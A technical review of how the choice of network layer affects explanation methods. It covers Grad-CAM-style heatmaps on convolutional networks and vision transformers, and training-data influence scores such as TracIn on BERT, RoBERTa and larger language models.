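| NormGrad | 3 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 10 | 81.9 | 64.8 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 83.9 | 70.3 | 13 (10 on difficult) | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 82.3 | 67.9 | Input | 75.8 | 53.0 |

Selective NormGrad keeps only the positive products of gradient and activation, then takes their norm. Guided backpropagation lets only positive gradients through each ReLU during the backward pass.

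The best layer depends on the method, and for ResNet50 the algebra explains much of the pattern. Global average pooling follows the network's last stage, so the gradient there is the same at every position. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation therefore give the same map apart from scale and negative values, which explains why their results are nearly tied. The plain gradient can't localise an object at that layer because it is uniform, so its best result has to come from an earlier layer. NormGrad's map at the last stage varies across positions only through the activations, which are the same for every class.

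VGG16 has no such pooling, yet Grad-CAM and gradient times activation score almost the same there too. Averaging the gradient therefore did little harm at VGG16's last layer, at least for finding one point on the object. It did much more harm at earlier layers of ResNet50.

Rebuffi and colleagues also write that the earliest layer never gave the best result. Their scores contain one exception, guided backpropagation on VGG16, although its 75.8% is the lowest VGG16 score for all images in the table above.

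### Testing the class-sensitivity explanation

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the combination of averaging and early features. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient, only the activations can separate a cat from a dog. To check whether the activations do this, they trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy rose with depth in both networks, so early activations carry less readily usable information about class. A second measure, the spread of average activations between images, also mostly rose with depth. It fell over the last two layers of VGG16, but Rebuffi and colleagues trust this measure less because it depends on the scale of the activations.

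This supports the first half of the explanation, but it concerns the features, not the heatmaps. To test whether the heatmaps also change with the class, Rebuffi and colleagues computed two VGG16 maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, one for the class with the highest predicted probability and one for the class with the lowest. The second class is almost certainly absent from the photo, so the correlation between the two maps should ideally be about zero.

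Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation (which passes only positive contributions backwards) gave correlations close to 1 at all layers, so their maps barely depended on the class. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation gave negative correlations, because features that raise the score of the likely class tend to lower the score of the unlikely one. By this test, Grad-CAM does respond to the class. Changing the class changes the channel weights and therefore the map, but the new map does not necessarily highlight the right object.

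On VGG16, excitation backpropagation, one of the two class-insensitive methods, had pointing scores of 77.5% on all images and 57.8% on the difficult ones. A contrastive version, which subtracts the map for a "not this class" output to remove the evidence that the classes share, scored 82.1% and 67.0%. Its maps also had the correlation closest to zero. On ResNet50, the same change raised the score from 84.5% to 90.7% on all images and from 71.5% to 82.2% on the difficult ones. Class sensitivity evidently helps, and it helps more when the image contains distracting objects.

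But even without class sensitivity, both methods beat the centre baseline comfortably. A map that marks whatever object is in the photo, regardless of class, still finds the right one most of the time. Grad-CAM's early-layer maps in ResNet50 did worse than the centre baseline, so confusion between classes can't be the only problem. Another plausible cause is the small receptive fields that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. A channel that responds to edges will be active all over the photo, including places with no object.

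### Channel weights without gradients

At early layers, Grad-CAM's weights also come from gradients that have passed through more of the network, and such gradients can be noisy. This noise could cause the decline even if the early features were good enough. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) helps separate these causes with an experiment that kept one weight per channel but obtained the weights without gradients.

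The method enlarges each channel's activation map to the size of the photo and uses it as a mask. One version of a channel's weight is the model's confidence in the class when given only the part of the photo where the channel is active. Another is the drop in confidence when that part is hidden, and a third combines the two. The method then combines the weighted channels as Grad-CAM does.

Englebert and colleagues scored the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photos by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred photo and restores pixels in order of their heatmap value. The score is the model's average confidence in the class as the pixels are restored, so a good map scores high. Deletion replaces the original photo's pixels with blurred ones in the same order, and a good map scores low. Both tests measure the effect on the model's confidence and don't use the object's position. The next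 table gives the results for the combined weights at single layers. The differences are as published and may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Layer tested | VGG16 insertion | Deletion | Difference | ResNet50 insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
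| Second | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| First | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

On VGG16, the overall score falls at every step towards the input, and in the example maps the early layers highlight things all over the photo. Features that don't separate the classes, combined with a single weight per channel, seem to be enough to make an early map inaccurate. Noisy gradients can't be the cause here because the method doesn't use gradients, though they may still make Grad-CAM's maps worse.

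In ResNet50, however, the second-to-last layer tested scores better than the last for all three kinds of weight. The deletion score improves, while the insertion score stays at 0.65 or drops slightly. Higher resolution is a likely reason. For photos of this size, ResNet50's last layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, while the second-to-last layer tested has 14 by 14, as does VGG16's last convolutional layer. A finer map can pick out a smaller set of important pixels, and removing those lowers the model's confidence sooner.

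In the pointing game, by contrast, Grad-CAM did best at ResNet50's last stage. The experiments used different weights, but the tests also require different levels of detail. A coarse map is good enough for placing one point on an object, but less good for ranking 50,000 pixels. The best layer can therefore change with the test, even for one network.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Comparisons between heatmap methods have often changed the layer along with the method. In their original tests on VGG-16, for instance, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with gradients at the pixels. Grad-CAM misplaced the object in 56.5% of cases, while the pixel gradients misplaced it in 61.1%. It is therefore unclear how much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the method and how much from the layer.

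Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, separated the effect of the method from the effect of the layer by running every method at the same layers. They treated the network up to a chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and applied each method to the rest. They mainly compared the methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet152, then extended the comparison to all depths of seven convolutional networks.

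Their test images were grids of four photos. They chose photos that the model classified with at least 99% confidence, so each photo should contain strong evidence for its own class. The score for a class is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution in cell } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings:

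- In GridPG, the model processes the whole grid as one image, and any photo can affect any class score.
- In DiFull, each photo goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. The other three photos cannot affect its score, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong.
- In DiPart, each photo has its own classifier, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so some influence can leak across the borders.

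In the last two settings, the top-left and bottom-right photos also belong to the same class. This can show when a method marks everything that resembles the class, whether or not the model used it.

In the GridPG setting, gradient times input and integrated gradients did poorly at the pixels, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Both methods improved steadily towards the last layer, where they roughly matched Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was poor until close to the last layer. Applied at the input of VGG19, it typically scored below the 0.25 that evenly spread attribution would score, and its maps followed edges in all four photos. This fits the below-centre scores in the pointing game, since a method that marks edges everywhere will often point at the background.

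Rao and colleagues base their strongest claim, that some apparent differences between methods vanish in a fair comparison, on the agreement at the last layer. For ResNet152, though, this agreement follows from the algebra. The network ends the same way as ResNet50, so Grad-CAM again matches gradient times activation apart from a constant scale factor and negative values, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times activation. The grid score ignores negative values and is a ratio, so the scale factor cancels and the three methods must get the same score.

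VGG19 is the more informative case because several fully connected layers follow its convolutions, so the methods could have disagreed. They still gave similar results, as did occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the score. The same photos tended to be easy or hard for all four methods. So most of Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel-level gradients in this test came from the layer it uses.

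The agreement doesn't extend to every method. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation stayed noisy at VGG19's last layer. Several Grad-CAM variants that weight the channels differently still localised poorly for about half the images, as did RISE, which covers the image with random masks.

The methods that had agreed also differed again in DiFull. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients were nearly perfect at every layer because the gradient is zero wherever a photo can't affect the score. Stretching a coarse map over the image caused the small errors at later layers. Grad-CAM did worse at the last layer in DiFull than in GridPG because it marked both photos of the repeated class, although only one could have influenced the score. A channel that responds to butterflies gets one weight for the whole grid, so Grad-CAM highlights every butterfly. Two methods can therefore locate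 the object equally well even when one of them attributes the score to something the model couldn't have used.

### Smoothing a map computed at the pixels

A pixel-level map that fails the grid test may contain no information about location, or the information may be obscured by noise. Rao and colleagues tried blurring the maps, replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. On VGG19, heavily blurred integrated gradients maps at the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM maps at the last layer, even though the integrated gradients maps explained the entire network.

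They also checked whether the two methods succeeded on the same images. The rank correlation between the scores of pixel-level integrated gradients and last-layer Grad-CAM was 0.30 without blurring and 0.78 with a blur window 129 pixels wide. On ResNet152, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.48. The correlation for gradient times input rose less, from 0.20 to 0.44 on VGG19 and from 0.10 to 0.18 on ResNet152, at the best window sizes.

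Rao and colleagues explain the gain by how attributions add up. Apart from biases, gradient times activation has the same total at every layer. If a unit near the output depends mostly on a small patch of the image, the values of the pixels in that patch add up to roughly what the patch contributed to the score. Single pixels in the patch can have large positive and negative values, and blurring makes these cancel.

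The explanation also implies that blurring should fail in networks with batch normalisation, which shifts activations to centre on zero. This scrambles the signs of the products and moves part of the score into bias terms. ResNet152 uses batch normalisation, unlike the standard VGG19. When Rao and colleagues tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer systematically improved gradient times input. Integrated gradients kept more of its gain from blurring on ResNet152, which is consistent with the explanation because its total equals the change in output whether or not the network has biases.

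Attribution at early layers thus performs poorly partly because of scale. The gradients at the pixels of VGG19 show where the object is only when they are summed over an area. Blurring is unlikely to help Grad-CAM in the same way at an early layer, because averaging has already discarded the differences in the gradient between positions. Blurring also spreads some attribution across the borders between photos, which slightly lowers the DiFull scores.

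### Two late layers of one DenseNet

In a DenseNet, "the last layer" is ambiguous, and Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that two candidates for it give opposite results.

Their test measures class sensitivity. For each photo, they computed one map for the model's first-choice class and one for its second choice, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They drew 1,000 ImageNet photos for each network, kept those it classified correctly, and compared five methods from the Grad-CAM family with their own, CASE. CASE removes from the gradient the part that the target class shares with the three classes the model most often confuses with it.

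All six methods passed at the last convolution of DenseNet-201, but only CASE and Score-CAM passed at norm5, the final normalisation layer before pooling. Grad-CAM's p-value rose from below 0.0001 at the convolution to 1 at norm5, which in this one-sided test means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%. All the methods also passed at the last convolution in five copies of the network trained on another dataset, CIFAR-100, so the result there did not depend on a single training run.

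Williamson and colleagues explain the contrast by sparsity. On average, fewer than 20 channels were active per class at the convolution, compared with around 1,050 at norm5. They conclude that a few selective channels separate classes better than many shared ones, and that layers closer to the classifier aren't always better for attribution.

The last convolution's maps may differ between classes partly because they omit evidence that the classes share. Each layer in a DenseNet block adds a few channels to a stack that all later layers take as input. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution adds 32 channels, while norm5 processes the full stack of 1,920. The proportions, fewer than 20 of 32 and 1,050 of 1,920, are fairly similar. More importantly, the classifier receives the full stack, so a map made at the last convolution describes the contribution of only 32 channels and leaves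 out the other 1,888, which reach the classifier by another route.

That evidence can be real, because the model's first and second choices are often closely related classes, such as two breeds of terrier, and the same ears and muzzle may support both. Grad-CAM's proof for DenseNets applies to the activations just after norm5, once ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. The layer with better class sensitivity is therefore further from the activations the proof covers.

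Results on VGG-19 confirm that the more class-sensitive heatmap does not always mark the pixels with more influence on the model. LayerCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position, failed the overlap test, while CASE passed it. But removing the top 5% of pixels chosen by LayerCAM lowered the model's confidence by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE. CASE's map may still be more useful to someone who wants to know why the model preferred one terrier to another.

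### Vision transformers

All of these tests used convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the photo into square patches and treats each as a token. Attention can move information between any two patches from the first layer on, so a token in a late layer may hold information from anywhere in the photo, which weakens the link between its position and its content.

Grad-CAM's usual choice, the last layer, also fails in the standard vision transformer, where the classifier uses only one extra token, the class token. The patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use activations from at least slightly earlier in the network.

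Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also had to choose a layer when they built concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent features like "yellow beak". They computed each vector by subtracting the average activations of image segments without the feature from those of segments with it. For convolutional networks, they used the last convolutional layer. For two vision transformers, they used layer 6, about halfway through, because they reasoned that middle layers balance spatial detail and meaning.

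Elisha and colleagues' vectors matched the intended concepts less well in the transformers. Average similarity on new segments was 0.53 for ViT-Base and 0.68 for ResNet50. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of working with patches, but the architecture and the relative depth changed together, so these numbers can't isolate the effect of the layer. A layer that is good for recognising a concept also may not be good for locating the evidence behind a prediction. The researchers produce heatmaps only for convolutional networks, because tokens in transformers don't correspond reliably to places in the image.

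### Well-placed maps that misdescribe the model

Localisation tests assume that the model relied on the object, but the classifier of doctors and nurses did not. Englebert and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to spot abnormal bone X-rays and looked at two images that the model labelled abnormal, only one of which contained a fracture. In both, the heatmap lay mostly on the plaster cast. A localisation test would count that as a miss, and someone using it to choose a layer would prefer one whose map landed on the fracture, even though the model probably relied on the cast.

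The grid tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two photos showed dogs of different breeds. The model classified each photo correctly on its own, but in the combined image, features of the second dog raised the score for the first dog's breed. Attribution to the second dog lowers the GridPG score, even though that attribution describes the model accurately.

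Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with rules for passing the output score backwards through the network. How well it localises depends on how much extra weight the rules give to positive contributions. The version that Rao and colleagues first tested localised well at the input, the middle and the end. When they varied the weighting, localisation was good everywhere with a lot of extra weight, but poor with little or none, especially at the input. The first result therefore does not show that a good enough method makes the choice of layer unimportant.

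Rao and colleagues argue that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs of the last layer's map back to the pixels. The input-level map then looks good because the last-layer map did, and it leaves out negative contributions that the network computed between the input and the last layer. They also show that one can rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that LRP gives high scores to pixels with no influence on the result.

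DiFull can detect errors of this kind when the attribution falls in a disconnected photo. Within the correct photo, it cannot distinguish the pixels the model used from those it ignored, so Rao and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

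## Retraining experiments comparing first-layer and last-layer influence

Influence scores have a more direct test than object location. Researchers delete the training examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction changes. Yeh and colleagues applied this test to language classifiers in 2022, and their results challenged the common practice of computing influence on the last layer.

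### Case deletion

The test is called case deletion. For one test example, an influence method scores every training example, with positive scores for proponents and negative scores for opponents. Yeh and colleagues remove the $k$ strongest proponents, retrain, and record the change in the model's output for the correct class $c$:

$$\mathrm{DEL}_+(x', k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x', \Theta_{+;k}) - f_c(x', \Theta)\big]$$

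Here $x'$ is the test example, $\Theta$ is the original set of weights, and $\Theta_{+;k}$ is the set of weights after retraining without those proponents. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over several retraining runs, because two runs on the same data end with different weights. $\mathrm{DEL}_-$ is the same quantity for opponents. If the scores are right, deleting proponents lowers the output for the correct class and deleting opponents raises it.

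Yeh and colleagues average each quantity over several values of $k$ to get one number per method, which they call an area under the curve. A good method has a proponent score well below zero and an opponent score well above zero.

Deleting groups has two advantages over deleting single examples. The effect of one example is easily lost in the random variation between runs, and someone trying to fix a wrong prediction usually has to change several examples anyway. Garima and colleagues pointed out that removing one of several near-identical copies may change nothing even if the copies matter together, and deleting groups partly answers this objection. However, TracIn estimates how an example changed the loss during the original training run, while deletion measures what happens in a different run.

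In an earlier test, Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photos and ranked each photo by its influence on its own loss, which should be large for mislabelled photos. The top fifth of the last-layer TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled photos, compared with less than half for two older methods. But those methods also used the last layer, so the result gives no reason to prefer the last layer over others.

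### The cancellation hypothesis

Yeh and colleagues suspected that some weights receive large gradients from nearly every training example, and that these gradients mostly cancel out. These weights hardly move during training, but they add large positive and negative amounts to the influence scores.

They illustrate this with a linear model and two training examples. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, with all parameters starting at zero. Example A has only the first feature and a target of 1, and example B has only the second feature and a target of −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the initial gradient on the bias $b$ is −1 for A and 1 for B. If gradient descent uses both examples at each step, their bias gradients always cancel and the bias never moves.

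For a test example identical to A, A has an influence of 1 through both the bias and the weights. B has an influence of −1 through the bias, so it counts as an opponent although it shares no feature with the test example. B's influence through the weights is 0.

The cancellation ratio measures this effect for any set of weights $W$:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \left\lVert \partial \ell(x_i, y_i)/\partial W_c \right\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

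The numerator sums the sizes of the gradients, each multiplied by the step size $\eta_c$, over all training examples $i$ and checkpoints $c$. The denominator sums how far the weights moved between checkpoints. For the two-example model, the ratio is 1 for $w_1$ and infinite for the bias.

The ratio also rises when gradients point in unrelated directions. Two perpendicular gradients of length 1 together move the weights by about 1.41 instead of 2, so the ratio is about 1.41 even though nothing cancelled. Sentences with no words in common have perpendicular gradients on the embedding table, so the ratio probably overstates cancellation there.

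Weights with a high ratio may still matter in a deletion test. If two large groups of examples pull a weight in opposite directions, the weight stays where it is, but deleting one of the groups would move it.

Yeh and colleagues first tested the idea on biases. They trained a small convolutional network that sorted articles from the AG News dataset into four classes with 87% accuracy. It had 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, including 102 biases. The cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved the proponent score from −0.036 to −0.065 and the opponent score from 0.011 to 0.046, so they left biases out of all their later experiments.

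### Layer by layer in a news classifier

The hypothesis extends to layers if late layers use the same features for most examples. To check this, Yeh and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different examples at each layer of the same network. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then ran TracIn and case deletion using the weights of one layer at a time, and also using all the weights together.

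| Weights used | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | Proponent score | Opponent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The last layer does badly and has the worst opponent score of any layer. Deleting its supposed opponents lowered the output for the correct class when it should have raised it. Gradient similarity rises steadily with depth, as the hypothesis requires, but the other measures don't follow depth as closely. The third layer has a higher cancellation ratio than the last layer and a worse proponent score, which has the wrong sign.

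The cancellation ratio predicts the proponent scores better than depth does. Sorting the five rows by the ratio also sorts them by proponent score, but not by opponent score. The rows all come from one network, and one row combines the others, so they are little evidence for a general rule. Vitel and Chhabra later found little or no correlation between the ratio and filtering results in larger models.

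Using all the layers works nearly as well as using only the first. Yeh and colleagues emphasise that the first layer did better on proponents, and they suspect that including the late layers does harm. But the difference on proponents is small, and on opponents using all the layers was ahead by 0.001. These results are stronger evidence against using the last layer alone than against using all the layers.

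The embedding table also has far more weights than the last layer (3.2 million versus 440), so the comparison changes the amount of information in the gradient as well as the depth of the layer.

In an earlier version of *First is Better Than Last for Training Data Influence* (2022), Yeh and colleagues gave another explanation besides cancellation. They argued that the final activations keep mostly information about the output and lose too much about the input. If so, a last-layer score's ranking depends mostly on error similarity.

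Their evidence came from comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Of the 100 training comments that last-layer TracIn ranked highest, on average 49 were among the 100 with the largest errors, and only 22 were among the 100 with the most similar features. One training comment was among the top 20 proponents or top 20 opponents for 39 of 40 randomly chosen test comments. Garima and colleagues had noticed the same problem with misclassified training examples and removed them from their lists by hand.

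### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues proposed computing TracIn on the word embeddings. Only a sentence's own words have non-zero gradients there, so the dot product reduces to a sum over the words $w$ that the two sentences share:

$$\text{embedding score}(x, x') = \sum_{\text{shared } w} g_w(x) \cdot g_w(x')$$

Here $g_w(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on sentence $x$ with respect to the embedding of word $w$, and the formula omits the sum over checkpoints. The paper's formula has a minus sign in front, but its published scores follow the usual convention, in which proponents have positive scores. The score is still slower to compute than a last-layer score. In the convolutional network, comparing one training example with one test example took about 0.4 milliseconds using the embeddings and 0.008 milliseconds using the last layer.

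The formula resembles a count of shared words, except that each word's gradient also depends on the sentence around it. The comments about laziness mentioned earlier show how much this can matter. The training comment, labelled harmless, tells someone who is "too lazy" to fix their tags that they are supporting an AI takeover, and finishes by urging them to end it and kill it. The first of the two toxic test comments accuses someone of being too lazy to remember anything and mentions ending conversations. The second talks about the lazy days of summer and then politely advises the reader to end their life.

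| Shared token | Score with first test comment | Score with second test comment |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.62 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.30 | −3.12 |
| you | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| to | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| too | −0.27 | not shared |
| Start token | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| End token | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Published total | −9.24 | −3.45 |

The published word scores don't quite add up to the totals. Both totals are negative, so the training comment is an opponent of both test comments, as expected from its opposite label. "Lazy" occurs in all three comments, but its contribution is 30 times larger where the test comment also uses it as an insult. "End" contributes little when it refers to ending a conversation, and ten times as much when it refers to ending a life. A plain word count would score these matches equally.

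One variant reduces computation by keeping only the ten positions in each sentence with the largest gradients. This also prevents an unimportant word from building up a large score by appearing many times.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

The main experiments used BERT, a transformer that researchers often fine-tune (train further) as a text classifier. For the toxicity task, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small version on 50,000 comments and reached 96% accuracy. They chose 20 toxic and 20 harmless test comments, deleted between 10 and 100 training comments at a time, and retrained ten times for each deletion. By their count this took 48,000 fine-tuning runs, which is why such tests are rare.

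They repeated the experiment on AG News with 100 test articles, and on the toxicity task with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They also repeated it with a larger BERT on MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. On MNLI they used 30 test pairs and deleted up to 5,000 training pairs.

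Each cell below gives the proponent score, then the opponent score.

| Method | Toxicity, BERT | AG News, BERT | MNLI, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.021 / 0.028 | 0.006 / 0.026 | 0.001 / 0.003 |
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.018 / 0.033 | – | −0.011 / 0.023 |
| Representer points | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.016 / 0.028 | – | −0.004 / 0.012 |
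| TracIn, embeddings | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.166 / 0.130 | – | −0.030 / 0.033 |
| TracIn, embeddings, top ten | −0.099 / 0.151 | −0.174 / 0.131 | −0.198 / 0.169 | −0.038 / 0.030 |
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.001 / 0.006 |
| TracIn, start and end tokens only | 0.016 / 0.014 | −0.017 / 0.023 | – | −0.001 / 0.010 |

Influence functions use second derivatives of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example, and representer points compare final activations. Both did about as badly as last-layer TracIn, so the weakness isn't specific to TracIn.

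With BERT on toxicity and AG News, the embedding scores were roughly five to eight times as large as the last-layer scores. The standard deviations were at most 0.007, far too small to explain the gap. On MNLI, deleting 60 examples chosen by a version of the embedding method changed the prediction more than deleting 5,000 chosen by last-layer TracIn.

The embedding method still performs best with RoBERTa, but its effects are less than a third as large as with BERT on the same task. Its lead over last-layer influence functions is well within the standard deviations, which range from 0.013 to 0.027. Yeh and colleagues call the improvement significant, which is hard to reconcile with their own error estimates.

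They also tried to repair wrong predictions, which is closer to what someone would use the method for. They chose 40 misclassified comments on which BERT had been uncertain. Deleting 50 opponents selected by the top-ten embedding method and retraining corrected the mistake 73% of the time. Selecting the opponents with last-layer influence functions corrected it 33% of the time, but retraining without deleting anything corrected it 30% of the time. The last-layer method therefore barely improved on chance variation between training runs. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.01% with either method.

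### Separating the layer from word overlap

Moving from the last layer to the embeddings passes the gradient through more of the network and also makes the score ignore every word the two examples don't share. Either change could be responsible for the improvement.

The word-matching control in the table partly separates them. TF-IDF, a standard measure of text similarity, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Yeh and colleagues kept the error similarity from last-layer TracIn and replaced the feature similarity with TF-IDF. On toxicity, this closed about 60% of the gap between the last layer and the embeddings for proponents and about 30% for opponents. On AG News, it closed a little under half of both gaps. Since only the feature similarity changed, the last layer's features must account for a good part of its poor results.

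On MNLI, word matching did no better overall than the last layer. A single "not" can reverse the correct answer in this task, so counting shared words helps little. The embedding method still had a large effect, which is the best evidence that its gradients contain information beyond word overlap.

The opposite control uses only the start and end tokens, whose gradients pass through the whole network but involve no matching of content words. It did no better than last-layer TracIn on toxicity or AG News. First-layer gradients were therefore not enough by themselves, and most of the improvement came from comparing them at shared words.

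The second layer of the news classifier has no filter for exact matches, because its convolution uses the same weights for all words, yet its proponent score was almost equal to the first layer's. Its inputs are the embeddings of five neighbouring words, so the score still compares the words in the two texts, but less strictly.

Yeh and colleagues then minimized the overlap by scoring each toxicity test comment against only the 5,000 training comments that had the least in common with it. They also froze the word embeddings, so training changed only the other weights. The embedding method scored −0.018 and 0.026, compared with −0.006 and 0.010 for last-layer TracIn. Without the start and end tokens and other frequent tokens, the embedding method's scores moved closer to zero, to 0.003 and 0.001. So common tokens can provide some information about influence between comments with different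 vocabulary, but the effect is small.

In TracIn's derivation, a training example affects the test loss by moving the weights. The embeddings were frozen in this experiment, so their true contribution to influence is zero. Their gradients are not zero, however, which makes their cancellation ratio infinite. Under the cancellation hypothesis, the embedding gradients should therefore be ruled out, yet they gave the best scores. They were useful here as a measure of similarity between comments, not as an estimate of what the embedding layer learned.

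The embeddings had to be frozen because, when they were trained as usual, no method found low-overlap comments whose deletion changed the prediction in the expected direction. Yeh and colleagues suggest that similar embeddings move apart during ordinary training, so that learning about one word no longer carries over to the other. If so, the influence between low-overlap comments may have been too weak to find. Every method may also have missed influence that was there. Case deletion can't distinguish these possibilities because it deletes only comments that some method has selected.

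### Partly trained models and text generation

Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about cancellation to models that output a single classification and have all their weights trained. If only the last layer is fine-tuned, a last-layer score already includes every weight that changed, so there is no reason to expect the embeddings to give a better estimate of influence.

Text generation also differs because its errors contain information about content that a toxicity label lacks. In a two-class task, errors can differ between examples only in sign and size. A generative model has an error at every token position, with one entry for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Two positions usually have similar errors only if the model should have predicted the same token at both, or wrongly favoured the same alternatives. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data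 Attribution* (2026) builds an attribution method for generative models on gradients at the output layer, where each pair of token positions contributes its own product of error similarity and feature similarity.

In one early test on a generative model, however, TracIn worked best on the embedding layer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia. They then ran TracIn on different sets of layers to find which sentences had taught the model a given fact, counting a sentence as correct if it stated the same fact. They had scaled every gradient to the same length, which stops examples with large errors from dominating, so such examples can't explain why the last layer did worse.

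But a search method called BM25, which matches words and never uses the model, did better still. Akyürek and colleagues scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. BM25 scored 77.6, while TracIn scored 48.6 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 62.4 with checkpoints from the original training. Sentences that state the same fact usually contain the same names, so a method can score well on this test by matching words, whether or not those sentences changed the model.

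To reduce this advantage, Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about made-up entities, wrote each entity's name in four ways and paraphrased the relations between them. TracIn then scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. The TracIn figure is for the best combination of layers, so it doesn't show whether the embedding layer keeps its lead when the names no longer match.

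## Filtering experiments on larger language models

Yeh and colleagues measured influence in BERT and RoBERTa only at the two ends of the network. At ICLR 2026, Vitel and Chhabra presented a comparison of layers throughout four transformers, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They used influence scores to look for mislabelled training examples, removed the ones they suspected, and measured the retrained model's accuracy, whereas the earlier work explained one prediction at a time.

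### Removing mislabelled examples

Vitel and Chhabra used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). From each dataset they took up to 4,500 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples. They turned every task into a choice between two labels and flipped 20% of the training labels at random.

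Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large (24 layers), Llama-3.2 1B (16), Qwen-2.5 1.5B (28) and Mistral 7B (32) with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices placed beside them. In every attention layer, they added these matrices to the queries, which help determine which tokens a head takes information from, and to the values, which hold that information. They also trained the output head, which produces the class scores. In RoBERTa-Large, this came to 1.5 million trainable parameters out of 355 million. Vitel and Chhabra kept the word embeddings frozen but still computed gradients for them.

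After fine-tuning for ten passes through the data, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They computed influence separately for the embeddings, for each quarter of the attention layers, and for the output head. A training example's score was its average influence on the validation examples. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, retrained from the original starting point, and recorded the best test accuracy. They repeated all this with ten random seeds.

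Vitel and Chhabra call the removed examples the "least influential", which can be misleading. The filter removes examples with strongly negative scores, which are the strongest opponents of the validation set, not the examples with the smallest effect.

Two baselines show what a filter could achieve. One removes a random 30% of the training data, and the other uses the known label flips to remove every mislabelled example, plus enough clean ones to reach 30%.

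### Cosine influence and DataInf

Vitel and Chhabra tested three ways of scoring influence. With a single checkpoint, TracIn is just the dot product of the training gradient $g$ and the validation gradient $g'$. A training example with a very large gradient can therefore get an extreme score even if its gradient points in a mostly unrelated direction. Cosine influence removes this effect by dividing by the lengths of both gradients:

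$$\mathrm{Cosine}(z, z') = \frac{g\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scales gradients in the same way to stop outliers from dominating its scores. This scaling can make label errors harder to find. When a model's prediction differs from a wrong label, its error is large, so the size of the gradient is evidence of a label error, but cosine influence discards it.

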